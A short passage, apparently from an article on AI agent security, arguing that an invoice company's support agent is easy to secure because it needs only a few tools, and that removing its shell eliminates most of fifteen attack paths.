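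The invoice company's support agent is much easier to secure. It needs perhaps five tools and has no reason to run code or open network connections. If the company removes the agent's shell, most of the 15 paths disappear, and a person can check the rest in an afternoon.
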